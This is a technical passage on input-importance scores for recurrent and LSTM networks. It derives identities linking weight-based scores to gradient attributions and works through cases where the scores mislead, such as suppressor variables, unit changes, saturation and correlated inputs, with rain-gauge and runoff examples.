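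An analyst can also score the final weights or average over the whole training run. *Supervised Feature Selection via Ensemble Gradient Information from Sparse Neural Networks* accumulates gradient information for each input throughout training, while the network's connections are changing. *VAE deep learning model with domain adaptation, transfer learning and harmonization*, a brain-imaging study with 19,900 inputs, took each weight's mean over all training iterations as the importance of its input. The mean includes the early iterations, when the weights still reflect their random starting values. To judge which means were larger than expected by chance, the study built a reference distribution by shuffling the order of the inputs and retraining the network 1,000 times. Without this test, the method needs only one training run.

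## How parameter scores relate to attribution methods

Parameter scores and attribution methods use many of the same derivatives, so a few lines of algebra show where two scores are the same and where they differ.

### Weight times gradient and gradient times input

An input value $x_{t,j}$ enters a recurrent network only through the sums

$$a_{t,i} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_{t,j} + (U h_{t-1})_i + b_i .$$

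Let $\delta_{t,i} = \partial L/\partial a_{t,i}$ be the signal that reaches unit $i$ at step $t$ during backpropagation, including the effects that pass through later steps. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \delta_{t,i}\,x_{t,j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,j}} = \sum_i \delta_{t,i}\,W_{ij} .$$

Multiplying the first equation by $W_{ij}$ and adding over units gives the same double sum as multiplying the second by $x_{t,j}$ and adding over steps:

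$$\sum_i W_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \;=\; \sum_i\sum_t W_{ij}\,\delta_{t,i}\,x_{t,j} \;=\; \sum_t x_{t,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,j}} .$$

For each input variable, weight times gradient, summed over the variable's column of the input weight matrix, equals gradient times input, summed over time. This holds for every example, whether or not the network is trained. It also holds when the output $F$ replaces the loss, and in an LSTM, where $i$ runs over all $4m$ rows. The gradient profile of Chan and colleagues is therefore gradient times input, computed on the loss and recorded batch by batch.

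The two-unit linear network from the previous section provides a check. Input $x_1$ has a weight of 2 to each unit. The first unit keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, the second keeps 50%, and the output is the first unit minus the second. If $x_1$ equals 1 at the last two steps, it contributes to the output as follows.

| | Latest step | One step earlier | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
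| Unit 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Unit 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The last column and the bottom row both add up to 0.8. But taking absolute values before adding gives $x_1$ a sum of 6.8 for the weight scores and 0.8 for the input scores. For the other input, $x_2$, also set to 1 at both steps, both sums are 1.7. Absolute weight times gradient therefore ranks $x_1$ first by four to one, while absolute gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first by about two to one. Squaring the scores before adding produces the same two rankings, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 23.4 and 1.5 for the weight scores and 0.64 and 1.49 for the input scores. The rankings differ because some terms cancel within each gradient before the absolute value or square is taken, and the two methods cancel different terms. A weight's gradient sums over time steps but keeps units separate, so two units whose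 effects cancel still count as two important connections. An input's gradient sums over units instead, separately for each time step.

### Relevance propagation and integrated gradients

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation is the chain rule for gradients with the slope of each unit's activation function replaced by the ratio of the unit's output to its input. The slope and ratio are equal for a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In networks of such units, relevance propagation therefore reduces to gradient times input, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed, provided the calculation includes the bias terms. Recurrent networks mostly use tanh, whose slope and ratio can differ widely. At an input of 2, the slope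 is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48.

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, extended relevance propagation to weights, to decide which ones to protect while fine-tuning a language model. At each matrix multiplication $C = PW$, their rule gives half the relevance to the inputs $P$ and half to the weights:

$$R(P_{tj}) = \tfrac12\sum_k P_{tj}W_{jk}\frac{R(C_{tk})}{C_{tk}}, \qquad R(W_{jk}) = \tfrac12\sum_t P_{tj}W_{jk}\frac{R(C_{tk})}{C_{tk}} .$$

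Summing the first over positions $t$ and the second over outputs $k$ again gives the same double sum, so the total relevance of the weights leaving an input equals that input's relevance over the whole sequence.

Integrated gradients has a weight version too. With a baseline of zeros, shrinking every input by a factor $a$ has the same effect on the network as shrinking the whole input matrix by $a$. Hence

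$$\sum_t \mathrm{IG}_{t,j} = \int_0^1 \sum_i W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial W_{ij}}\bigg|_{aW}\,da ,$$

which is weight times gradient averaged while the input matrix grows from zero to its trained value. For $F = \tanh(2x)$ at $x = 1$, plain weight times gradient gives 0.14 because the unit is nearly saturated. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both give 0.96, which is the whole output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these two methods, along with a third called DeepLIFT, all distribute a fixed total and differ only in how they divide it. Weight times gradient, summed over all the inputs, also adds up to the output in a ReLU network without bias terms, and to the change from the zero baseline in a linear network. With tanh units it generally has no such total.

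### What the column norm measures after training

At a minimum of the training loss, the weight gradients average to zero over the training data. By the identity above, the signed average of gradient times input, computed on the loss, is therefore also zero for every input, however much the network uses it. Gradient times input computed on the output does not have this problem, because training does not push the output's gradient towards zero.

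Training often adds a penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{ij} W_{ij}^2$. At a minimum of the penalised loss the average of $\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$ is $-\lambda W_{ij}$ instead of zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t x_{t,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t,j}} = \sum_i W_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = -\lambda\,\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the training loss changes as input $j$ is scaled up. The squared column norm therefore measures how much the training loss would fall if the input were scaled up slightly. A 1% increase would lower the loss by about $0.01\,\lambda\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2^2$.

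For a single rain gauge whose readings have variance 1, with a target equal to the reading and half the squared error as the loss, the best weight at $\lambda = 0.25$ is $1/(1+\lambda) = 0.8$. Scaling the reading by $p$ gives a loss of $\tfrac12(1-0.8p)^2$. Its derivative at $p=1$ is −0.16, which matches $\lambda w^2 = 0.25 \times 0.64 = 0.16$ in magnitude. However, setting the reading to zero raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.5, an increase of 0.48, which is three times the increase estimated from the derivative.

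*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) proves the relation in matrix form for a weight matrix that acts once per example. For a recurrent network, the relation needs the extra sum over time steps. In the paper's experiments with five-layer ReLU networks classifying small photographs, the correlation between the two sides of the equation was weak for most of training, then rose sharply and became nearly perfect close to convergence.

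The relation therefore requires a stationary point, and practitioners who stop training when held-out error stops falling usually do not reach one. When the penalty is small, even a small leftover gradient matters. If $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a column has norm 2, the right-hand side is −0.0004, and a leftover gradient of length 0.0002 along that column is enough to cancel it.

The penalty also determines which norm appears. A penalty of $\lambda\sum|W_{ij}|$ gives $-\lambda$ times the sum of absolute weights. A penalty of $\lambda\sum_j\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2$, which can set whole columns to zero, gives $-\lambda$ times the $\ell_2$ norm.

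Decoupled weight decay breaks the relation. The AdamW optimiser, for example, divides each weight's average gradient by the root mean square $v_{ij}$ of its recent gradients, and shrinks the weight in a separate step. The weight stops drifting roughly where $\mathbb{E}[\partial L/\partial W_{ij}]/v_{ij} = -\lambda W_{ij}$, so the marginal gain becomes $\lambda\sum_i v_{ij}W_{ij}^2$. If two columns have the same norm but one has gradients ten times as noisy, its marginal gain is ten times as large. Without batch noise, $v_{ij}$ would shrink with the gradient until both were close to zero.

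### The Fisher score and the inputs' own size

Let $\gamma_{t,i} = \partial F/\partial a_{t,i}$ be the signal computed from the output rather than the loss. In a network that takes only one step, $\partial F/\partial W_{ij} = \gamma_i x_j$. For the runoff network with error variance $\sigma^2$, the Fisher scores in column $j$ therefore add up to

$$\sum_i \mathcal{I}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[x_j^2\sum_i\gamma_i^2\Big] .$$

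The sum over $\gamma_i^2$ is the same for every input, and the weights in column $j$ affect the score only through that sum. An input with zero weights can therefore score as high as one the network uses, or higher.

For instance, let $F = \tanh(x_1 + 0\cdot x_2)$ and $\sigma = 1$. Suppose $x_1$ is −1.22, 0 or 1.22 with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and $x_2$ is independent with the same variance. The squared slope of tanh is 1 at zero but 0.086 at ±1.22. The used input, $x_1$, scores 0.086 because the slope is smallest when $x_1$ is far from zero. The unused input, $x_2$, scores 0.39, the average squared slope.

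A parameter-importance score can be high for a zero weight on a varying input, even though the network doesn't use the input through that weight. This is a fault when the scores are used to rank inputs, but not in continual learning, where changing the weight could change what the network does on old tasks.

Over $T$ steps, the derivative becomes $\sum_t\gamma_{t,i}x_{t,j}$, so the score now depends on how the input varies over time. Suppose the signal $\gamma_{t,i}$ is the same at every step. An input that stays constant throughout each sequence, such as a basin's altitude, contributes $T$ times its value. Its squared sum averages $T^2$ for variance 1, whereas white noise of the same variance averages $T$. Over 365 daily steps, the constant input therefore scores 365 times as high. Slowly varying inputs fall in between. For example, a temperature series with a day-to-day correlation of 0.9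 that decays geometrically with lag would score about 18 times as high as white noise over a year.

Forgetting limits the advantage of a constant input over white noise. If the signal shrinks by a factor $u$ for each step back in time, this advantage approaches $(1+u)/(1-u)$ on long sequences, or 19 for $u = 0.9$.

*Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* tested whether repeated use inflates Fisher scores by training networks to repeat a binary pattern. The average score rose rapidly when the pattern grew from 5 to 40 steps, but not when the pattern stayed at 5 steps and zeros padded the sequence to the same lengths. The paper concludes that demands on working memory raise the scores, not sequence length alone. However, the scores were for recurrent weights, and a zero adds nothing to $\sum_t\gamma_{t,i}x_{t,j}$, so the experiment does not show how much scores in the input columns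 rise for slow inputs.

Multiplying each Fisher score by its squared weight removes the first problem, because unused inputs then score zero. The result is

$$\sum_i W_{ij}^2\,\mathcal{I}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i\Big(\sum_t W_{ij}\,\gamma_{t,i}\,x_{t,j}\Big)^2 ,$$

the average sum of squared weight times gradient, computed on the output. For the sequence in the table, this is $3.8^2 + 3^2 = 23.4$ for $x_1$ (with $\sigma = 1$), so it shares the tendency to count cancelling units twice. In a linear network with a single unit there is nothing to cancel. The weighted score is then the variance of the input's contribution to the output, divided by $\sigma^2$. The advantage of slow inputs remains, but there it is real: with equal weights, a constant input does move the prediction more than white noise.

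### Input gradients as a global ranking

To rank inputs by their gradients over a whole dataset, analysts usually take the root mean square, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\partial F/\partial x_j)^2]}$. For one step, the chain rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2\Big] = W_{:j}^\top K\,W_{:j}, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}[\gamma\gamma^\top] .$$

The matrix $K$ records how strongly each unit affects the output and which units work together or against each other. Replacing $K$ with the identity matrix gives the squared column norm. If the inputs are standardised and independent of $\gamma$, the Fisher score times $\sigma^2$ is the sum of $K$'s diagonal and includes no weights. Under the same conditions, the version multiplied by squared weights includes the weights but uses only the diagonal of $K$. In the two-unit example, the off-diagonal entries of $K$ are −1 at the latest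 step and bring the gradient for $x_1$ to zero. A recurrent network has a separate $K$ for each lag.

Training can make column norms and gradients agree. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that in a trained network $W^\top W$ is proportional to the average gradient outer product, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top]$. The diagonal of $W^\top W$ holds the squared column norms, and, as *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) shows, the diagonal of the average gradient outer product holds the mean squared gradients. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85 in feed-forward networks with five hidden layers. For that test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first-layer weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights from the final ones,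 so column norms computed without these steps may agree less well with the gradients.

The method was also used to find out what a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces relied on. The network had large first-layer weights and gradients around the eyes. Replacing the eyes in the test photographs lowered its accuracy by 27.22%, while replacing the lips lowered it by only 3.66%.

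Later work explains part of the agreement. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, traced it to changes that gradient descent makes to the weights. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in a linear feed-forward network with $L$ layers, $W^\top W$ equals the gradient matrix raised to the power $1/L$. The proof assumes that adjacent layers start balanced, meaning $W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$, or that weight decay gradually balances them.

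With a single output, the power rescales every entry by the same factor, so the column norms are exactly proportional to the gradients at any depth. For example, if two inputs have gradients of 3 and 4, a balanced two-layer network has column norms of 1.34 and 1.79, which are also in the ratio 3 to 4. This proportionality fails in the two-unit example because the layers are not balanced. Weight decay would have removed the large weights on $x_1$ that cancel at the output.

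This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear networks. Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample with the target $[x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+$, where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative values to zero. The two matrices differ only in their off-diagonal entries, so both scores still rank the two inputs equally. In a construction by Boix-Adsera and colleagues, with the target $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, the two scores rank the inputs in opposite orders. The input is $(1,1,0,0)$ in all but one in 100,000 examples, and in the rest each entry is 0, 1 or 2 at random. After training, the weights were concentrated on $x_3$ and $x_4$ and the gradients on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the cosine similarity between the two matrices was below 0.068.

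In this case the weights better indicate which inputs the network relies on. If the network computes the target exactly, shuffling $x_3$ raises the mean squared error several thousand times as much as shuffling $x_1$. The gradient for $x_1$ is 0.02 for almost every example, but $x_1$ almost never changes. Tansley and colleagues note that the ansatz has also held up in experiments on recurrent networks, although there is no proof like theirs for those networks.

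### Choosing how to average the gradients

The root mean square gives extra weight to examples with large gradients. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, treat it as one member of a family,

$$M_\alpha = \Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big|\frac{\partial F(x_n)}{\partial x_j}\Big|^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean absolute gradient, $\alpha = 2$ the root mean square and $\alpha\to\infty$ the maximum. They warn that an input with strong effects on only a few examples will rank low. Suppose one input has a gradient of 1 every day, and another has a gradient of 5 on one day in a hundred and zero otherwise. The second scores 0.05 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$ and 5 at the maximum, and it overtakes the first at about $\alpha = 2.9$. A flood forecaster and a reservoir manager might reasonably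 want different values of $\alpha$, so Pizarroso and colleagues plot the whole curve.

The root mean square and the maximum follow from different limits on how far the inputs can shift. The root mean square corresponds to shifting every example's input by up to the same small amount and adding up the squared changes in output. The maximum corresponds to limiting the total squared shift across all examples, because the worst case then puts the whole shift on the most sensitive example.

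For recurrent networks, the definition of importance must also specify which time steps count. For a network with one output per sequence, Horel and colleagues define a variable's importance using only the derivative with respect to its latest value. In the two-unit example, this gives $x_1$ a score of zero, although the derivative with respect to its value one step earlier is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for $x_2$. Adding the squared derivatives over all steps before taking the square root includes that earlier value.

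### Dependence, reliance and necessity

Dependence is the easiest of the three to settle. If an input's column norm is zero, the output does not depend on that input anywhere in the input space. A positive norm does not prove dependence, because the contributions of different units can cancel. A positive root-mean-square gradient does prove it, since some small change in the input must change the output. A gradient of zero on the available data does not rule dependence out, because the output could still respond to the input under conditions the data do not cover. For example, snow cover might matter only above 50 °C. Neither version of the Fisher score can prove dependence or rule it out.

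Reliance also depends on how much an input varies, which gradients don't measure. Tansley and colleagues consider the function $\tfrac1n\cos(n^2x_1) + x_2$. With $n = 10$ and $x_1$ uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the root-mean-square gradient is 7.1 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. But the $x_1$ term always stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. If a network computes this function exactly and $x_2$ has variance 1, shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error by 0.01 and shuffling $x_2$ raises it by 2.

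The same gap appears in less contrived functions. Horel and colleagues tested their gradient ranking on 10,000 simulated examples of

$$y = \cos x_1 + \sin x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 + \tfrac{1}{100}x_5 + \text{noise},$$

with independent standard normal inputs. As they expected, the trained network's score for $x_3$ was twice that for $x_4$, $x_5$ scored almost nothing, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ scored about the same. The true root-mean-square gradients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.66 and 0.75. Yet shuffling them in the true function raises the squared error by 0.40 and 0.86, so reliance on $x_2$ is more than twice as great. The cosine is flat around zero, where most values of $x_1$ fall, and its steep parts on either side lead to similar outputs.

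For a linear network with independent inputs and errors uncorrelated with those inputs, an input's permutation importance under squared error is twice the variance of its contribution. The Fisher score multiplied by squared weights therefore ranks inputs correctly by reliance when the linear network has a single unit. The column norm does too if there is also only one step and the inputs are standardised. Outside such cases, permutation importance measures reliance directly and the other scores approximate it.

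None of these scores measures whether an input is necessary, because they all come from one trained network, and testing necessity requires comparing it with another trained without that input. For example, the weight can be split arbitrarily between two identical rain gauges unless a penalty fixes the split. With $\lambda = 0.25$, each gauge gets a weight of 0.44, so their norms and gradients are equal and well above zero. Shuffling one gauge raises the loss by 0.25, but retraining without it raises the loss by only 0.014.

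## What can be proved about when the scores mislead

### A column of zeros

A weight-based score on its own proves only what Tank and colleagues guarantee, that an input series with a column of zeros has no effect on the network. An LSTM uses the value $x_{t,j}$ only after multiplying it by the weights in that column, so when they are all zero, no change to the series can reach the gates or the cell state. The gate weights must be zero as well as the cell-update weights, because otherwise the input could still open and close the gates and so change how much the network stores of everything else.

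The guarantee assumes that no other input carries the variable's values. The Ajichay model receives both the previous day's runoff and a three-day mean of runoff. If the mean includes the previous day, that day's runoff could still affect the forecast even if its own column were zero. Tank, Covert and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* that in feed-forward networks that take past values as separate inputs, the columns for every lag must be zero. In a network with several outputs, a zero column removes the variable from all of them, so the 2018 paper uses a separate network for each target series.

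The converse is false because an input's non-zero weights can cancel, as those of $x_1$ did in the linear two-unit example. Tank and colleagues acknowledge this, and they train with a penalty that favours zero columns over cancelling ones, which makes cancellation less likely but does not rule it out.

Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so it matters what a small column norm proves. In the simple recurrent network, tanh never has a slope above 1. Let $\lVert U\rVert$ be the largest factor by which the recurrent matrix can lengthen a vector. If variable $j$ changes by at most $M$ at each of $T$ steps, then

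$$|\Delta F| \;\le\; \lVert v\rVert\,\lVert W_{:j}\rVert_2\,M\,\big(1 + \lVert U\rVert + \dots + \lVert U\rVert^{T-1}\big).$$

A small column norm proves a small effect only if the recurrent weights make the effect of earlier inputs fade. For example, with a column norm of 0.01, $\lVert v\rVert = 1$ and $M = 2$, the prediction can change by at most 0.04 when $\lVert U\rVert = 0.5$ and by at most 0.4 when $\lVert U\rVert = 0.95$. When $\lVert U\rVert = 1$, the bound over 365 steps is 7.3, which is too large to be useful if the target has variance 1.

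### Units

If an input changes from kilometres to metres, its values become 1,000 times as large. Dividing its weights by 1,000 keeps every prediction the same, but the column norm is now 1,000 times smaller. More generally, multiplying an input by $c$ and dividing its weights by $c$ has these effects:

| Score | Effect |
|---|---|
| Column norm, input gradient | Divided by $c$ |
| Fisher score | Multiplied by $c^2$ |
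| Weight times gradient, Optimal Brain Damage saliency | None |
| Permutation importance | None |

Changing an input's units moves its column norm and its Fisher score in opposite directions, so the input can fall in one ranking and rise in the other.

The table compares two versions of one trained network, but retraining in the new units gives a different network. Under plain gradient descent, each step on the rescaled input's weight is $c$ times as large and the target weight is $c$ times smaller, so the network learns that input $c^2$ times as fast.

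Standardising, which divides each input by its standard deviation, makes the original units irrelevant. But the size of the weight then depends on the standard deviation, which a single bad reading can inflate. Suppose a sensor fault puts one reading of 1,000 into a record of 1,000 daily values that otherwise have variance 1. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 32, and the weight must grow by the same factor to give the same predictions on all the other days.

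Scaling inputs to the range from 0 to 1, as in the Ajichay study, can rank them differently than standardising does. For example, two standardised inputs might have equal column norms, with one spread evenly over a range of 3.5 standard deviations and the other, like daily rain, having rare peaks and a range of 20. Converting the same network to 0-to-1 inputs multiplies each norm by that input's range in standard deviations, so the input with rare peaks then scores nearly six times as high as the other.

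### Rescaling inside the network

A similar freedom exists between layers of ReLU units. For any $a > 0$, $[az]_+ = a[z]_+$, so multiplying everything that enters a unit by $a$ and dividing everything that leaves it by $a$ changes nothing. In a recurrent ReLU network with a factor $a_i$ for each unit, the change is

$$W_{ij} \to a_i W_{ij}, \qquad b_i \to a_i b_i, \qquad U_{ik} \to \frac{a_i}{a_k}\,U_{ik}, \qquad v_i \to \frac{v_i}{a_i}.$$

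If two inputs feed different units, their column norms can have any ratio. The function $[x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+$ is symmetric in its inputs, yet the norms can be 10 and 1, or 1 and 10. Standardising the inputs does not prevent this.

For each unit, weight decay favours the scaling that makes the incoming and outgoing weight vectors equally long. In a network that computes $4[x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+$, this gives input weights of 2 and 1, which rank the two inputs in the right order.

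Networks with tanh units don't have exactly this freedom, but they nearly do when the weights are small. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $10\tanh(0.1x)$ and $20\tanh(0.05x)$ differ by at most about 0.25%, although the second has half the input weight.

### Memory

Input columns contain no recurrent weights, so they cannot show how long an effect lasts. Suppose a linear network adds up two units, each with its own input:

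$$h_t = w\,x_t + u\,h_{t-1}.$$

The unit for $x_1$ has input weight $w = 1$ and recurrent weight $u = 0$, so it has no memory. The unit for $x_2$ has $w = 0.2$ and $u = 0.95$. The column norm for $x_1$ is therefore five times that for $x_2$.

If an input stays constant, the unit's value approaches $w/(1-u)$ times that input, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. The unit with memory takes six steps to overtake the other. If instead each input is white noise with variance 1, the unit's variance is $w^2/(1-u^2)$, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.41 for $x_2$. Most inputs lie in between. For a series whose correlation from one step to the next is $r$ and decays geometrically, the variance is

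$$\frac{w^2}{1-u^2}\cdot\frac{1+ur}{1-ur}.$$

| Correlation $r$ between steps | Variance contributed by $x_1$ | Variance contributed by $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white noise) | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 1 (constant) | 1 | 16 |

If the inputs are independent and uncorrelated with the errors, these variances determine the ranking by reliance. The correct order reverses at $r = 0.44$, although the weights stay the same and both inputs have variance 1 throughout. Any score computed from the weights alone gives the same ranking in every row of the table, so it must be wrong in some of them. Including the recurrent weights would not fix this, because the missing information is in the data.

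### Saturated gates

The function $\sigma$ is almost flat far from zero. For $x$ between −1 and 1, an input gate $\sigma(2x + 10)$ stays between 0.9997 and 1. The weight of 2 would be large in most LSTMs, but the input can change what the gate lets through by only 0.03%. If the constant is −10 instead, the gate stays below 0.0004 and blocks almost all of the matching cell update, so the weights into that update hardly matter either.

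A forget gate is different because its effect compounds, so a gate that looks saturated on any one day can still control the network's memory over a year. The same $\sigma(2x + 10)$ used as a forget gate keeps 99.97% of the cell state per step when $x = -1$. After 365 steps that leaves 88%, compared with 99.8% when $x = 1$.

Saturation can also hide an important input. Suppose $x$ is always −1 or 1 and the gate is $\sigma(20x)$. The input switches the gate fully off or on, but the gate's derivative with respect to $x$ is about 0.00000004 at both values. The gradient is therefore close to zero even though the input matters, while the column norm is large. The norm is still only a rough measure, because raising the weight from 20 to 40 would increase it but barely change the gate.

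### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, many different weightings fit almost equally well. If two rain gauges have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the target is their average, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 predict it exactly. Putting all the weight on one gauge gives a mean squared error of 0.005, about 0.5% of the target's variance, and a little noise in the data can hide a difference that small.

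The random starting weights determine how two identical gauges are ranked. Both gauges' weight columns receive the same gradient at every step, so plain gradient descent moves them by the same amount and preserves the initial difference between them. In a model with one weight per gauge, if the weights start at 0.1 and −0.1 and are trained to sum to 1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, and swapping the starting values reverses the ranking.

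Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two equally good models score a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful (agree with each model's own scores), stable (stay the same for every retrained model) and complete (order every pair of inputs). A faithful and stable ranking would have to put each input in that pair above the other.

The proof is correct and very short, but it undermines importance scores less than the paper's title suggests. If one network uses gauge A and another uses gauge B, a score that explains what each relies on should differ between them. It is reasonable to expect scores to agree across networks when they are used to support claims about rainfall or about what training tends to produce. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores over many trained models and reporting ties, which helps assess those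 claims but does not explain what any single network relies on.

### Suppressor variables

An input can deserve its large weight and still carry no information about the target by itself. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. Channel $x_1$ contains the signal of interest $s$ plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat, while $x_2$ contains only the distractor:

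$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad s = x_1 - x_2 .$$

The best weights are 1 and −1. If $s$ and $d$ are independent, $x_2$ is unrelated to the target, and statisticians call it a suppressor variable. When the signal has variance 1 and the distractor has variance 4, the measures compare as follows.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with target | 0.45 | 0 |
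| Rise in squared error, input shuffled | 10 | 8 |
| Rise in squared error, retrained without input | 1 | 0.8 |

The weight on $x_2$ correctly reflects the model, which relies on that channel and needs it. But it would be a mistake to read the weight as evidence that the signal is present in $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues worry that a surgeon might use such weights to decide where to cut. A water manager could make the opposite mistake and close a gauge because its readings are uncorrelated with the flow, even though the network uses them to correct another gauge's readings.

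The suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in $x_1$, yet the optimal classifier gives $x_2$, the suppressor, twice the weight of $x_1$. That ratio depends partly on units, because $x_2$ varies much less. Standardising both channels would give $x_1$ 2.3 times the weight of $x_2$, but the suppressor's weight would still be far from zero, so better scaling reduces the problem without removing it.

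A period of time can also act as a suppressor. To detect a response to a stimulus, a classifier may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. Both periods then get large weights, although the earlier one contains no response. A recurrent network that stores a baseline from early steps would do much the same.

Many attribution methods also give suppressors credit. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived exact scores for a two-input classification problem. The gradient and permutation importance, among others, were non-zero for the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs was correlated. The *pattern*, which is the covariance between each input and the model's output, was an exception. In the example above, it is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

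The pattern can also mislead, because it finds inputs associated with the prediction whether or not the model uses them. If two gauges give identical readings and the model uses only gauge A, both gauges still have the same covariance with the output.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that importance scores should be non-zero only for inputs associated with the target, because people want to use the scores to check models, make discoveries and choose interventions. They also question what "using a feature" means when the model's output is statistically independent of that feature, as $x_1 - x_2$ is of $x_2$. The answer depends partly on how $x_2$ changes. If the heartbeat changes, both channels change and the output stays the same, but if only the reading of $x_2$ changes, such as when a sensor fails, the output changes. Shuffling $x_2$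 simulates the second kind of change. So the proposed rule suits someone looking for the source of a signal, but someone deciding which sensors to maintain needs a score that is non-zero for suppressors such as $x_2$.

The paper also points out that you can't identify a suppressor from the weights alone, or from a ranking based on them. The same weights of 1 and −1 could occur if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent and each contributed its own information about the target.

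### Movement during training

History-based scores depend on weights moving during training, so they miss an important weight that starts at the right value. For example, if the target equals $x$ and the model $wx$ starts at $w = 1$, the gradient is zero and the weight never moves. Every history-based score is then zero, but shuffling $x$ raises the mean squared error by twice the variance of $x$. Echo state networks train only their output weights and leave their input and recurrent weights at their random starting values, so history-based scores cannot rank the inputs at all.

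A weight can also move and lower the loss during training, yet be useless by the end. Suppose $x_1$ equals the target and $x_2$ is the target plus independent noise of the same variance, with both inputs standardised. A linear model starts with weights of zero and learns by gradient descent in very small steps. The weight on $x_2$ first rises to about 0.29, because $x_2$ helps predict the target while the weight on $x_1$ is still small. It then falls back to zero as the weight on $x_1$ approaches 1.

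If the loss is half the squared error, training lowers it by 0.5. Synaptic Intelligence's running sum $\omega$ attributes 0.375 of this decrease to $x_1$ and 0.125 to $x_2$. The method then divides each share by the squared net movement of the input's weight plus $\xi = 0.1$. The weight on $x_2$ ended where it began, so $x_2$ scores $0.125/0.1 = 1.25$, while $x_1$ scores $0.375/1.1 = 0.34$. The method therefore ranks $x_2$ first, even though its column is zero and the finished model provably does not depend on it.

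### Impossibility theorems for attributions

Since the weights leave out so much, attributions computed from the network's output might seem safer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of them has a serious limit too. The class contains every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its average output over a baseline.
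- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution is what its own function would receive alone.

Integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores have both. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is a misreading.)

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions at one example $x$ and wants to know how the output responds when input $j$ changes by up to $\delta$. The person might want to know whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two possible behaviours. Sensitivity here means the lowest probability of detecting the second behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity the lowest probability of a correct negative in any model with the first. For every such test,

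$$\text{specificity} \;\le\; 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which tossing a coin also achieves.

An example with one input shows why. With a baseline of 0, the integrated-gradients score at $x = 1$ is $F(1) - F(0)$. The functions $x$, $\min(2x, 1)$ and $\min(3x, 2-x)$ all score 1 because they all go from 0 to 1, but near $x = 1$ the first is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. The score depends on the function's value at the baseline, far from $x = 1$, and a flexible model can do anything in between. The general proof constructs a model for any combination of local behaviour and attribution value.

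Two assumptions make this possible. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x$ but within the range of possible inputs. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and these attributions are reliable for them.

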